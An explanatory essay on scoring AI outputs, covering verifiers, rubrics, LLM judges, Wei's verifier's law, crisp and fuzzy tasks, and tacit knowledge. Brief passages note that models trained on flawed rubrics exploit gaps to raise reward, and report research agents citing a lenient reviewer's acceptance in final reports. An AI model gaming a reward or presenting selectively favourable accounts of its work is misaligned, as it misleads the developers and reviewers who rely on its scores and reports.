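# Which tasks can be given explicit criteria for training and evaluating AI systems

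## What does it mean to give a task explicit criteria?

An explicit criterion is a stated condition that a piece of work meets, fails, or meets to a stated degree. "The total is 418" is a criterion for a sum, and "the letter gives the date on which the lease ends" is one for a letter. "The letter is good" is not a criterion, since two readers can agree with it but apply it differently. Teachers and examiners have long written criteria down to make their marking consistent and open to challenge. AI developers have adopted the practice for language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. It works easily for arithmetic, but it is an open question how far it extends to legal advice, medical explanation or research, where good practitioners often cannot fully explain what makes work good.

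Both testing and training need a score. A developer who wants to know whether a new model writes better summaries than the old one can collect ten thousand from each, but can't tell which model is better until someone gives each summary a number, marks it pass or fail, or ranks it against others. In training, the score determines which way the model changes.

Reinforcement learning is the training method that uses such scores. The model produces several responses to one prompt, a scorer gives each response a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, for example, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew sixteen responses to each prompt and had a second language model score them. The procedure is the same wherever the reward comes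 from, so the model learns to produce whatever scores highly. When a program computes the reward by checking the response, the reward is called verifiable, and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). When the reward comes from a model that has learned to predict which of two responses people prefer, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

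### One summary, scored five ways

Suppose a company is about to sign a services contract and asks its lawyer for a two-page summary. One clause requires the company to pay within 45 days of receiving an invoice. Another lets the supplier suspend the service if payment is late, unless the company is withholding the money because of a dispute. Both clauses come from a worked example in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem et al., 2025). An AI system writes a draft that reads well and gets the 45 days right but leaves out the suspension clause. The scoring method determines whether anyone notices the omission.

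The most explicit method is a verifier, a program that scores an output without human judgement. It can count the pages, confirm that both parties' names appear and search for "45 days". According to the book *What Broke & Why* (2026), verifiers are attractive because they give the same score every time, immediately and at almost no cost. *VerIF* (2025), a method for training models to follow instructions, uses simple rules for word counts, paragraph counts and keywords, but style, tone and structure need a model that can read. The faulty draft passes all the simple rules. Requiring the word "suspend" would catch it, but would also let through a summary telling the client that the supplier may never suspend the service.

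Alternatively, the lawyer writes the summary she would have wanted, and the scorer measures how close the draft comes to this reference answer. The comparison is exact for a sum, where the reference answer is simply a verifier's answer key, but not for prose. Older metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words and phrases that two texts share, and they match expert opinion poorly. Enguehard and colleagues found correlations of about 0.05 to 0.25 with lawyers' ratings of relevance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A language model that reads both texts should do better here, because it can detect that the reference mentions suspension and the draft does not. But it may also mark down a good draft for differing from the reference. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, reports that in one test on German case solutions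 the model and the human graders disagreed most over presentation and over results that a candidate had reached by another line of reasoning. A reference answer is also written for a particular reader. Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *What to Read in a Contract?*, built a summariser for leases around the fact that the rights and duties worth reviewing differ for each party. A reference summary written for the supplier would therefore be a poor standard for the client's.

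A reference answer shows good work without stating which of its features matter. A rubric states them. It is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, that a person or a model applies to the output. For this contract it might ask:

- Does the summary say when payment falls due?
- Does it say that the supplier may suspend the service over late payment?
- Does it give the exception for disputes?
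- Does it avoid inventing duties that the contract does not contain?
- Could a reader without legal training follow it?

The draft now fails two items, and the score sheet shows which. Lawyers already review answers in a similar way. The four interviewed by Enguehard and colleagues said they break an answer into assertions, check each against the document, ask whether it is relevant to the question, and look for critical omissions. A language model that does the scoring, with or without a rubric, is called an LLM judge. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025, used one to score summaries and other legal tasks. Law firms supplied ideal responses and the elements that a correct response must contain, and the judge marked each element pass or fail. Lawyers working without AI passed 50.3% of the checks on summaries, and the best of the four tools passed 77.2%. The comparison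 covers only the elements that the firms thought to list.

A checklist can omit a substantial amount of what experts include. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) scored summaries of court cases against an expert-designed checklist of 26 items. Of the summaries written by human experts, 78% contained facts outside the checklist, 6.8 of them on average, taking up about a tenth of the text. A longer universal list may not solve this, because the required content depends on the document and the user, as *A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) points out. A rubric with the right items can also produce the wrong overall score. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, an LLM judge with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed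 all three for fundamental errors. Similarly, a contract summary that wrongly tells the client it can leave at any time may fail only one item out of twenty, even though that error could make the summary worse than useless.

The two remaining methods do without written criteria. In a preference comparison, the lawyer reads two drafts and says which is better. She can respond to qualities nobody listed in advance, such as emphasis, order, or a warning phrased so that the client will act on it. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys judged AI-written legal work both by comparison and by rubric. The researchers had created three levels of quality by instructing a model to write better or worse. The comparisons recovered the intended order far better than the rubric scores did, in less than half the time. However, the researchers estimate that about two thirds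 of the attorneys' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with its greater length. The choice alone therefore doesn't show whether a draft was preferred for being more complete or merely longer. A comparison is also relative, so one draft will be preferred even if both omit the suspension clause.

An overall judgement is a single verdict on the whole answer. For example, the senior partner reads the summary and says "seven out of ten" or "this can go to the client". She needs no second draft for comparison and no preparation. If she knows the contract, she would probably notice the missing clause, and, unlike the author of a reference answer, she could accept a sound summary of a kind she had not anticipated. But she could also miss the omission when busy, and her score of seven would not show that she had.

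### Consistent scores and meaningful scores

Reliability is how far repeated or independent scorings of the same work agree. Validity is how far a score reflects the quality that the scorer wants to measure. Any two teachers marking a ten-word spelling test will give the same child the same mark, so the test is highly reliable. It is also a valid measure of whether the child can spell those ten words. But it is a poor measure of writing ability, since a child who spells all ten may be unable to build a paragraph, while another who misspells four may write an engaging story. Validity therefore depends on what someone uses the score for.

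Like the spelling test, the contract summary's page count is perfectly repeatable but reveals almost nothing about whether the client will understand the deal. Expert verdicts, by contrast, tend to be hard to repeat. In a 1968 study cited by Nagl, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grade was 0.58, where 1 would be full agreement. Grades that vary this much between graders cannot track quality closely, however much the graders know. Averaging all 17 professors' grades raised the reliability to 0.96, but averaging only removes errors that differ between graders. Law grades also rise with length and legible handwriting, and if every professor shares this bias, the average keeps it.

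LLM judges can also agree with one another without agreeing with the examiners they stand in for. A careful rubric doesn't guarantee valid scores either. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that compared each dimension of a rubric with the rate at which customers went on to buy. Some dimensions tracked the purchase rate strongly and others hardly at all, a difference that high agreement among scorers would not have revealed. This weakness does more harm in training than in testing, because training pushes the model towards whatever raises its score. A gap in the rubric that an honest writer would rarely exploit can become the model's easiest route to a high reward.

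### Procedure, standard and check

Discussions of what AI can learn often conflate three questions about a task: whether someone can state the procedure for doing it, whether someone can state the standard of success, and whether someone can check a result with little effort and give it a reliable and valid score.

O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's distinction between ordinary software, which automates what people can specify, and trained neural networks, which automate what people can verify. In a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, Karpathy adds that by setting an objective and searching for a network that does well on it, developers can now obtain programs they could never have written by hand. However, "verify" covers both having a standard and being able to apply it, and people can have a standard without being able to apply it.

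| Task | Can someone state the procedure? | Can someone state the standard? | Is there a cheap, accurate check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a column of figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finding a proof in a formal mathematical language | No general recipe | Yes | Yes, by program |
| Naming the winner of an election ten years away | No | Yes | Not for ten years |
| Cooking a soup from a recipe | Yes | Not fully | Yes, by tasting |
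| Telling whether a picture contains a bus | No | Not fully | Yes, by looking |
| Deciding what a research finding implies | No | No | Often not |

The proof example illustrates why reinforcement learning can succeed at tasks for which no one could write a program directly. Mathematicians have no recipe for finding proofs, but the rules for a valid step are exact, and a proof checker can apply them to millions of attempts. In the election case, the standard is just as exact but can't help with training this year. Unlike the proof, the soup has a recipe, but an inspector would learn less about the soup by checking that the cook followed every step than by tasting it.

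The criterion "the picture contains a bus" names a standard without spelling it out. Almost anyone can sort the pictures at a glance, but nobody can write out the conditions on shape, colour and light that all pictures of buses meet and all other pictures fail. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this sort of knowledge tacit. Once people have labelled the pictures, a program can still score any number of guesses automatically, using the labels as an answer key. The labels record people's judgements of individual pictures and take the place of a written standard.

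*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls tasks crisp when they have clear evaluation criteria and experts reliably agree on the correct answers, and fuzzy when the standard is hard to specify and reasonable experts may disagree. It counts the bus example as fuzzy but easy to supervise, because human judgement of the result is sound. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement of the result is systematically flawed, and the paper places much research in this group. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it. A model rewarded for those physicists' approval would have learned to defend the aether. Collecting more of their verdicts would have made the reward more reliable without correcting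 the error.

Most professional work spans more than one row of the table. In the contract summary, "states the 45-day deadline" is a written standard that is easy to check. "Leaves out nothing that would change the client's mind about signing" also fits in a sentence, but checking it requires reading the whole contract and knowing the client's business. An experienced lawyer may see at once whether the summary gives each risk its proper weight, but be unable to turn that judgment into a rule.

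## Which properties make a task easy to score?

Checking a completed sudoku takes far less work than solving it. The solver tries a digit, works out what follows, and backtracks if it leads to a conflict. The checker only has to confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, which takes 27 short checks however long the puzzle took to solve. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) calls this gap the asymmetry of verification.

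Some tasks take as much work to check as to do. Without an answer to compare against, the only way to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers is to add them again. Checking can also be harder than doing the task. A writer can claim in one sentence that a treaty caused a war, and a fact-checker may need an afternoon in the library to find out whether it did. Wei's extreme case is a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose and years to test on a general population.

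He goes on to state what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training an AI system on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". A task is verifiable to the extent that it has five properties:

- Everyone agrees which solutions are good (objective truth).
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A developer can check many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution (low noise).
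- The check can rank several solutions to one problem, and not just sort them into right and wrong (graded reward).

For training, the amount of work needed to check an answer matters more than how it compares with the work of solving the task, so the list omits the ratio between the two. Checking the 900-digit sum takes as much work as solving it, but a computer adds the numbers almost instantly, so a developer could score millions of attempts.

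Speed and scale matter because training uses many scores. Suppose one round of reinforcement learning uses 1,000 prompts and draws sixteen responses to each, for a total of 16,000 responses. A verifier that takes one second per response would need about four and a half hours, or under three minutes if a hundred copies ran in parallel. A lawyer who takes ten minutes per response would need more than 2,600 hours, well over a working year, before the next round could begin.

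Low noise means that a verifier makes few random errors (reliability) and few systematic ones (validity). Random errors roughly cancel over thousands of answers, so they slow training without changing its direction. But if the verifier wrongly passes every answer that ends confidently, the model learns to end its answers that way.

Graded reward matters most on hard problems. When all sixteen responses fail, a pass/fail verifier returns sixteen zeros, which gives the training program no basis for favoring any of them. Wei concedes that most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) don't provide graded reward, but points out that averaging pass/fail results over many questions gives a continuous number. That average measures the model's overall performance, but it can't show which of sixteen wrong answers to one question came closest.

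One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one, has all five properties. A program checks that none of the eleven overlap or stick out, then measures the outer hexagon, with smaller sizes scoring better. Google's AlphaEvolve found better solutions to problems of this kind by using a language model to propose programs on a huge scale and an automatic scorer to select among them.

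### Preparing the check in advance

Wei observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. With an answer key, marking a competition mathematics problem becomes trivial. Checking someone else's code by reading it is tedious, but the programming-exercise site Leetcode runs each submission against test cases written in advance. Preparation doesn't always make checking quick or reliable. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players is enough to check most answers quickly, but a correct answer that names an obscure player still has to be looked up. A test suite can also miss faults or reject correct programs.

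The developer does not show the key to the model being trained. The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* calls such material privileged information. The verifier uses it during training, and developers hope the model will then solve new problems that have no key. AlphaEvolve instead searches for the solution to a single problem. If nobody has solved that problem before, there is no key, so the search depends on a check that works without one. Sudoku and hexagon packing allow such a check because of the natural asymmetry between solving them and checking a solution.

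Interesting unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check are scarce. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a collection of unsolved mathematics problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in which each contributor writes a program to verify any proposed solution. Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, said on Epoch AI's podcast that the bottleneck is finding problems that are unsolved, interesting enough and verifiable, a combination he called somewhat unnatural.

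For everyday work, the person who has just done a task may be the one who can most easily prepare a check for it. *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes a way to test AI on software engineering in which an engineer saves the code and a rough specification before starting a job. Once the engineer has finished, an AI system would turn the rough specification into a precise one, with conditions for an LLM judge to apply. The engineer already knows which parts are difficult, so checking those conditions, or grading an AI system's attempt directly, takes much less effort than it would for someone new to the job.

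### Why some tasks resist scoring

People call tasks "hard to verify" for quite different reasons, and what helps with one kind of difficulty may do nothing for another.

The least serious obstacle is the time and money that checking takes. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) lists web search among the tasks that are easy to verify, since anyone can click on a link to see whether the page is real. Reading the page to see whether it supports the claim takes longer, and doing this for an essay with sixty links could take a day. But a developer with enough money can pay someone to check every link, or check a random sample and accept some uncertainty.

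Spending more money doesn't make a delayed outcome arrive sooner. A model that forecasts an election ten years away will be obsolete long before anyone can score its forecast. A developer can avoid part of the delay by asking about the past. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after a model's training data cutoff. The results exist, so someone can score the model's predictions, but the model can't have memorised them. This works only where the past resembles the future the developer cares about.

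One-off decisions are hard to score even after the outcome is known. Suppose a company follows an AI system's advice to merge with a rival, and profits fall over the next five years. The advice may still have been good, because nobody can observe how the company would have done alone. Researchers testing a diet can recruit thousands of people, put half of them on it and compare the groups, so that luck evens out. The company can't test its merger this way because it makes the decision only once. Averaging over many companies' mergers would help if the cases were alike, but they usually aren't.

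In all of these cases, people may know what success would be. *Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes them from cases in which the goal itself is unclear. If two editors disagree over whether an essay should be provocative or balanced, more money or time won't produce the right score, and somebody has to choose between the two. A magazine can decide that it wants provocative essays and score them consistently, but its scores then measure fit with the magazine's taste, and a model trained on them will learn that taste.

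A task is fuzzy when its standard is unclear. Bowkis and colleagues take the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from alignment researcher Jan Leike's *Crisp and fuzzy tasks* (2024) and treat it as a spectrum. Work near the crisp end also tends to involve fuzzy decisions. For example, an AI system that probes another model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

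Some fuzzy tasks have measurable consequences. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, an April 2026 note by Charlie Griffin of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a document describing a company's culture. The document is hard to grade, but if it matters, it should eventually affect profit. Similarly, a good idea for making AI systems more capable should eventually improve benchmark results. These measures provide a clearer standard, but they arrive late and are influenced by many other things.

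When experts disagree, the developer at least knows that something is wrong. On hard-to-supervise tasks, experts may all agree on the wrong answer, as physicists once did about the aether. Bowkis and colleagues argue that repeated testing has corrected such errors well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology, where they are not. A model trained on expert approval would be rewarded for repeating the experts' error long before any such correction.

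Flawed judgement is also hard to study. In a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that measuring progress on this problem requires real-world tasks that people cannot judge unaided and that have a known answer. The last two requirements are hard to meet together, because if nobody can judge the work, it is unclear where the known answer would come from. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't. Specialists supply the answer, and researchers test whether a new method brings the other people's judgements closer to it.

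Finally, some checks are too dangerous to run. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct test of whether it works, but it may kill them. An experiment in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not predict what happens in a body. Griffin describes this as a trade-off between directness and safety, and thinks ordinary business tasks offer tolerable compromises. A developer could train a trading system on imaginary money, then on real money, and an irresponsible developer could even let it run a company. Each step adds risk but gives more informative feedback.

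Griffin doubts that alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, has comparable intermediate steps. Nobody can release a superhuman system, see whether it causes a catastrophe, and then correct it. Rewarding research that looks good to human reviewers is the safe substitute, but it again relies on flawed judgement. How serious this problem is depends on how far lessons from today's weaker systems apply to stronger ones, which Griffin names as a source of disagreement in the field.

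### Does ease of training follow ease of checking?

The law makes more sense if "proportional" is read loosely, to mean that better checks make training easier, other things being equal. Read literally, it means that a task twice as verifiable is twice as easy to train. Testing this would require a scale for verifiability and another for ease of training, such as the computing power needed for a given improvement, and nobody has measured the two and plotted one against the other. Wei also gives no weights for his five properties, so his account doesn't determine whether a fast but noisy check is better than a slow but accurate one.

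Wei adds that AI will solve all tasks that are possible to solve and easy to verify. This claim is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that an unsolved task is impossible or will be solved later. His prediction is more definite for problems with all five properties, which he expects AI to solve within a few years if they are solvable.

Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The benchmarks therefore consist almost entirely of tasks that are easy to check, so they can't show whether ease of checking explains the success or how systems do on tasks that are harder to check. *Benchmarking Real Work* raises the same concern about HCAST, a set of software tasks used to estimate how long a job AI systems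 can handle. If long jobs in real companies contain more fuzzy work than HCAST does, the estimates are too high for real jobs.

Progress might be quickest on tasks with easy checks for other reasons too. Developers put money and effort where they can measure improvement, and mathematics and programming have large bodies of written examples to learn from. These explanations overlap with Wei's, but they make it hard to say how much of the progress is due to verifiability alone.

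The best evidence for his claim comes from very large tasks with very precise checks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR, an AI system must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The system gets the documentation and a working copy of the program, which it can run on any input to see the correct output. According to Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, AI systems rebuilt a program whose original code is about 16,000 lines long. He guessed that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI, though he called the guess extremely speculative. He had meant the benchmark to be very hard, but systems could already do many of its early tasks before its release.

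Adamczewski attributes this to a specification so exact that the system can measure its progress and keep working. A check therefore supplies the reward during training and also identifies what still needs fixing while the system works.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt bases a forecast on the same contrast. He expects that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the tasks are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. He expects a 90% success rate only on tasks that would take a person closer to hours or days, so he does not expect reliable performance on very long tasks even when they are easy to verify.

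Any version of the law that counts only checks by program has trouble explaining why language models write well, since no program can score good prose. Bowkis and colleagues argue that writing, like spotting a bus in a picture, is fuzzy but easy to supervise, so people's judgements can serve as the reward. On this view, training needs a trustworthy score, and a program is the easiest but not the only way to get one.

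### A trial on open-ended research

AI research allows a more direct comparison because it contains both kinds of work. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by using a computer, have beaten human experts at some well-measured parts of it, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how well agents do when the task is a whole research question.

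The usual way to test AI-written papers is to submit them to a conference for anonymous review, but reviewers are inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when the tabular data a model receives has changed in character. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model credit and access to powerful processors for its experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They were unusually well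 prepared to judge because they had spent months on the same question.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents, with little human help beyond credentials and a fix for one software bug. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

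The reviewers found the agents' starting hypotheses sensible and similar to their own first ideas. The agents then dropped these hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model and, when these failed, concluded that no such signal would work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

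This pattern fits Wei's account. An agent learns at once that something is wrong when its code crashes, but it gets no such signal when it abandons a good idea too early. As a substitute, the agents could ask AI reviewers for comments, and these reviewers raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But the reviewers mixed serious faults with many minor complaints, and the agents added caveats when they should have rethought the study. When one lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents cited the recommendation in their final reports.

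Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a trustworthy AI reviewer could provide the reward for training better research agents. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft of either paper. This was the right verdict because both papers were bad, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Testing whether the reviewer can recognise quality would require giving it good papers too.

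Missing checks don't explain all of the failures. NeurIPS allows nine pages and both papers ran to ten, which would have been enough for rejection without review. A page count is among the easiest criteria to check, and the agents had clear instructions about length. The trial covered only two papers, and the reviewers had their own favoured approach to the question and knew that an AI system had written the papers. But a repeat on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced nearly all of the same failures, so they were not specific to one system.

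Rejecting every attempt can also hide improvement. Suppose reproducing an experiment correctly requires ten components, and three successive models get two, five and eight of them right. All three attempts fail, and a researcher who checks only whether the result is usable will see no progress until a later model gets all ten right. The task would also have looked untrainable at first, because a verifier can't separate good attempts from bad ones when every attempt is bad. Some tasks that now seem impossible to score may be in this position.

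The argument is persuasive where someone can list the components, but for research judgement, writing that list is much of the difficulty. The conference form used by Kirgis and colleagues gives more detail than accept or reject. For example, the personas paper got 3 out of 4 for originality but 1 out of 4 for clarity. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with newer models, which would show whether such scores are rising even while the papers still fail.

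Training on checkable tasks might also improve performance on the others. Bowkis and colleagues trace this hope to a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but are sceptical of it. They argue that models' success at writing is weak evidence, because models received human feedback on writing itself and did not need to transfer the skill from mathematics or code. A developer could choose a closer substitute, such as training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it learns to design better ones. But checking whether the skill had transferred would require scoring the new designs, and the developer would have used a substitute because there was no good way to do that.

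## Does the economists' distinction between codifiable and tacit knowledge predict what can be scored?

Economists call knowledge codifiable if someone can write it down so that another person can use it, and tacit if people use it but cannot fully state it. Labour economists have used the distinction to explain which jobs computers could take over. It is a much better guide to which tasks can be scored if one applies it to the standard of success rather than the method. In Go, for example, the best players can't fully explain how they choose their moves, but the result can be scored because anyone who knows the rules can work out who won.

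### What Polanyi meant

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in his 1966 account of tacit knowing that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example was that people can pick a familiar face out from a thousand others but usually can't say how. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts his next example, the Identikit, a police kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines. A witness who can't describe a suspect in words can still build a likeness from the kit, because she can tell when a drawing matches the face she remembers.

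The witness has no procedure for drawing the face and no written description of it, but she can reject a wrong nose. Rejecting it is close to making a preference comparison.

Most of Polanyi's other examples concern skills. A carpenter driving a nail attends to the nail and is only dimly aware of the hammer, although his feeling for the hammer guides his hand. A pianist falters if she starts attending to her fingers. In these cases the tacit knowledge is in the method, and an onlooker without that knowledge can still see whether the nail went in straight.

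Polanyi also held that written knowledge depends on tacit knowledge. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, quotes his claim that without it "all formulae, all maps and graphs, are strictly meaningless". If so, no written criterion is completely explicit. One item in a rubric for contract summaries may be whether a reader without legal training could follow the summary, but a grader can apply it only if she has a sense of what such readers find hard. A proof checker applies its rules without interpreting them, but a mathematician still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

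A rubric criterion only has to be clear enough that the people or models applying it reach the same verdict, even if someone with no background wouldn't understand it. A developer can measure whether the verdicts agree.

### Knowledge that nobody has bothered to write down

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter brought tacit knowledge into the theory of the firm in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They compared a firm's routines, its regular ways of doing things, with an individual's skills. A steelworks can keep producing good steel even if no employee could describe the whole process, because each knows her own part and how to respond to the others. Mina (2010), in *Knowledge and the Evolving Economy*, notes that they also treated tacitness as a matter of degree and held that documents and personal contact can replace or supplement each other, depending on what each costs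 and how well it works. A firm that opens a second steelworks can write a manual, send experienced staff, or do both.

Cowan, David and Foray (2000) centre their argument in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* on cost. They call the article "the skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge and think economists use the term far too freely. In Kimble's summary, they distinguish knowledge that people have already articulated, knowledge that they could articulate but haven't, and knowledge that nobody can articulate. They set the third kind aside as "not very interesting" and focus mostly on the second.

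Their main tool is the codebook, an authorised set of terms and rules that a group uses to interpret its messages. Sometimes a codebook exists but is rarely consulted. Researchers in a mature field may know the standard text so well that they check it only when they disagree or forget something, and a visitor who never sees them open it could mistake their knowledge for intuition. Other groups have never needed a codebook because everyone agrees about what they are doing. A dispute may lead to one if somebody has the authority to settle it and write down the rule. Without such an authority, the group may follow a guru instead.

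Experts asked for a rubric may be using a standard they no longer notice, or may never have stated one. A senior lawyer who "just sees" that a summary is bad may be applying a checklist she learned in training years ago, and a patient interviewer could recover it. Two partners who have never disagreed may have no stated standard, and may discover this only when they give the same draft different marks.

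Whether anyone writes the standard down then depends on the costs and benefits of doing so. Cowan and Foray (1997), in *The Economics of Codification and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, divide codification into building a model of the knowledge, creating a language for it and writing the messages. For a contract rubric, this would mean deciding which features of a summary matter, agreeing on what counts as a "material omission", and writing the items. Kimble points out that the model and the language can be expensive to create, especially when people disagree, and that the codebook needs maintenance as new entries introduce new terms.

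A law firm with one unusual contract has little reason to pay for codification, but an AI developer has much more, because a single rubric can score millions of responses. Cowan and Foray observed that technical change was generally lowering the cost of codification. Language models probably lower it further by drafting criteria in seconds, although an expert still has to check that the draft reflects her standard. On this view, some tasks that seem impossible to write criteria for lack them only because nobody has been willing to pay for the work.

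Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) argued in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* that Cowan and colleagues should have separated knowledge about the world (know-what) from skill (know-how). They also argued that a body of knowledge usually loses some of its character when it is written down, because most useful knowledge is partly codifiable and partly tacit, and that codification isn't always progress.

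The difficulty of putting skill into words matters more for teaching than for scoring. A trainee surgeon can memorise every step of an operation and still be unable to perform it. But a hospital can assess a surgeon's work without a written account of her skill if it can state what a good result is, such as a low rate of infection and a quick recovery.

The objection that codification loses knowledge applies to standards as much as to skills. Kimble cites Xerox, which in its early attempts to manage knowledge recorded how it thought people should do their work and ignored practical knowledge that later proved vital. A developer who builds a rubric from an official manual may leave out the same kind of knowledge. Writing a standard down can also make things worse if people come to treat the written part as the whole.

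### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't passed on. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that anyone lacks it. Much of what Cowan and colleagues want to codify is of this kind.

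Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body. A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing the physics. A full set of equations wouldn't help her because she couldn't apply them fast enough, though a machine might be able to.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community. For example, cycling through traffic requires both balance and an understanding of what drivers in that city expect of one another, and those expectations differ between places and change over time. Collins sees no way at present to write such knowledge down. The Cosmos Institute's *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* quotes his view that all knowledge consists partly of tacit rules "which may be impossible to formulate in principle".

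Collins was classifying what people need to know in order to act, but his categories apply equally well to standards of success. If an editor dislikes rhetorical questions but has never told her contributors, that part of her standard is relational, and they can learn it by asking her. Whether a chair is comfortable is somatic. No rubric settles it, but most people can sit in the chair and report, so a panel can produce a usable score. Whether a joke is in bad taste is collective. A rubric can record what a community thought at the time of writing, but may be out of date a few years later. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, found that written criteria miss more of a shared preference when more people take part in the judgement, which they regard as consistent with Collins's account.

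Science has collective standards too. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how language models gather data with how scientists build knowledge. It draws on a 2014 study in which scientists explained how they chose to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational-wave physics. A fringe paper can have equations, references and an abstract, so a checklist of such features would not exclude it. If physicists dismiss the paper in conversation and nobody publishes a rebuttal, the written record will not include their judgment, and training a model only on publications would give it little basis for ignoring the paper. The Cosmos Institute quotes a description of research that lists "what to ignore" among the things a scientist has to know, along with whom to talk to down the corridor.

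The physicists' judgement could still be scored. They could sort a few hundred papers into those worth reading and those not, and a model could learn to predict their choices. The philosopher Céline Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, as Martin Davies defines it. But if Collins is right about where collective knowledge resides, the model would also have to keep up with physicists as they change their minds, which it can't learn to do from old labels.

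### From following rules to learning from examples

Labour economists used the distinction between codifiable and tacit knowledge to make a forecast about jobs. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, such as bookkeeping, which a machine can do by following explicit rules. Computers were much less able to replace people in tasks for which nobody could write the rules, and they put truck driving in this group.

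In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), David Autor argues that computers can't do everything, even though information-processing equipment and software had grown from about 8% of private business investment outside housing in 1950 to more than 30% by 2012. People often have tacit knowledge of how the world works that they can't state, and a programmer can only write down what somebody can state. Autor named this obstacle after Polanyi, and he quotes Polanyi's remark that schooling in the theory of the motorcar can't replace a driver's skill.

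Autor also saw that computer scientists were trying to get round the paradox with machines that learn from examples, so programmers don't need to know the rules people apply. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, although nobody has written down everything a good driver knows.

ImageNet was the most famous set of examples. According to *How can we tell good AI from bad?*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began work on it in 2007 and used an online marketplace for small jobs to collect millions of human judgements about pictures. She wanted 1,000 different photographs of every kind of object, from violins to German shepherds. ImageNet was released in 2009, and a few years later a neural network trained on it easily won the competition that Li had set up. The column concludes that if a task can be measured, it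 can be automated.

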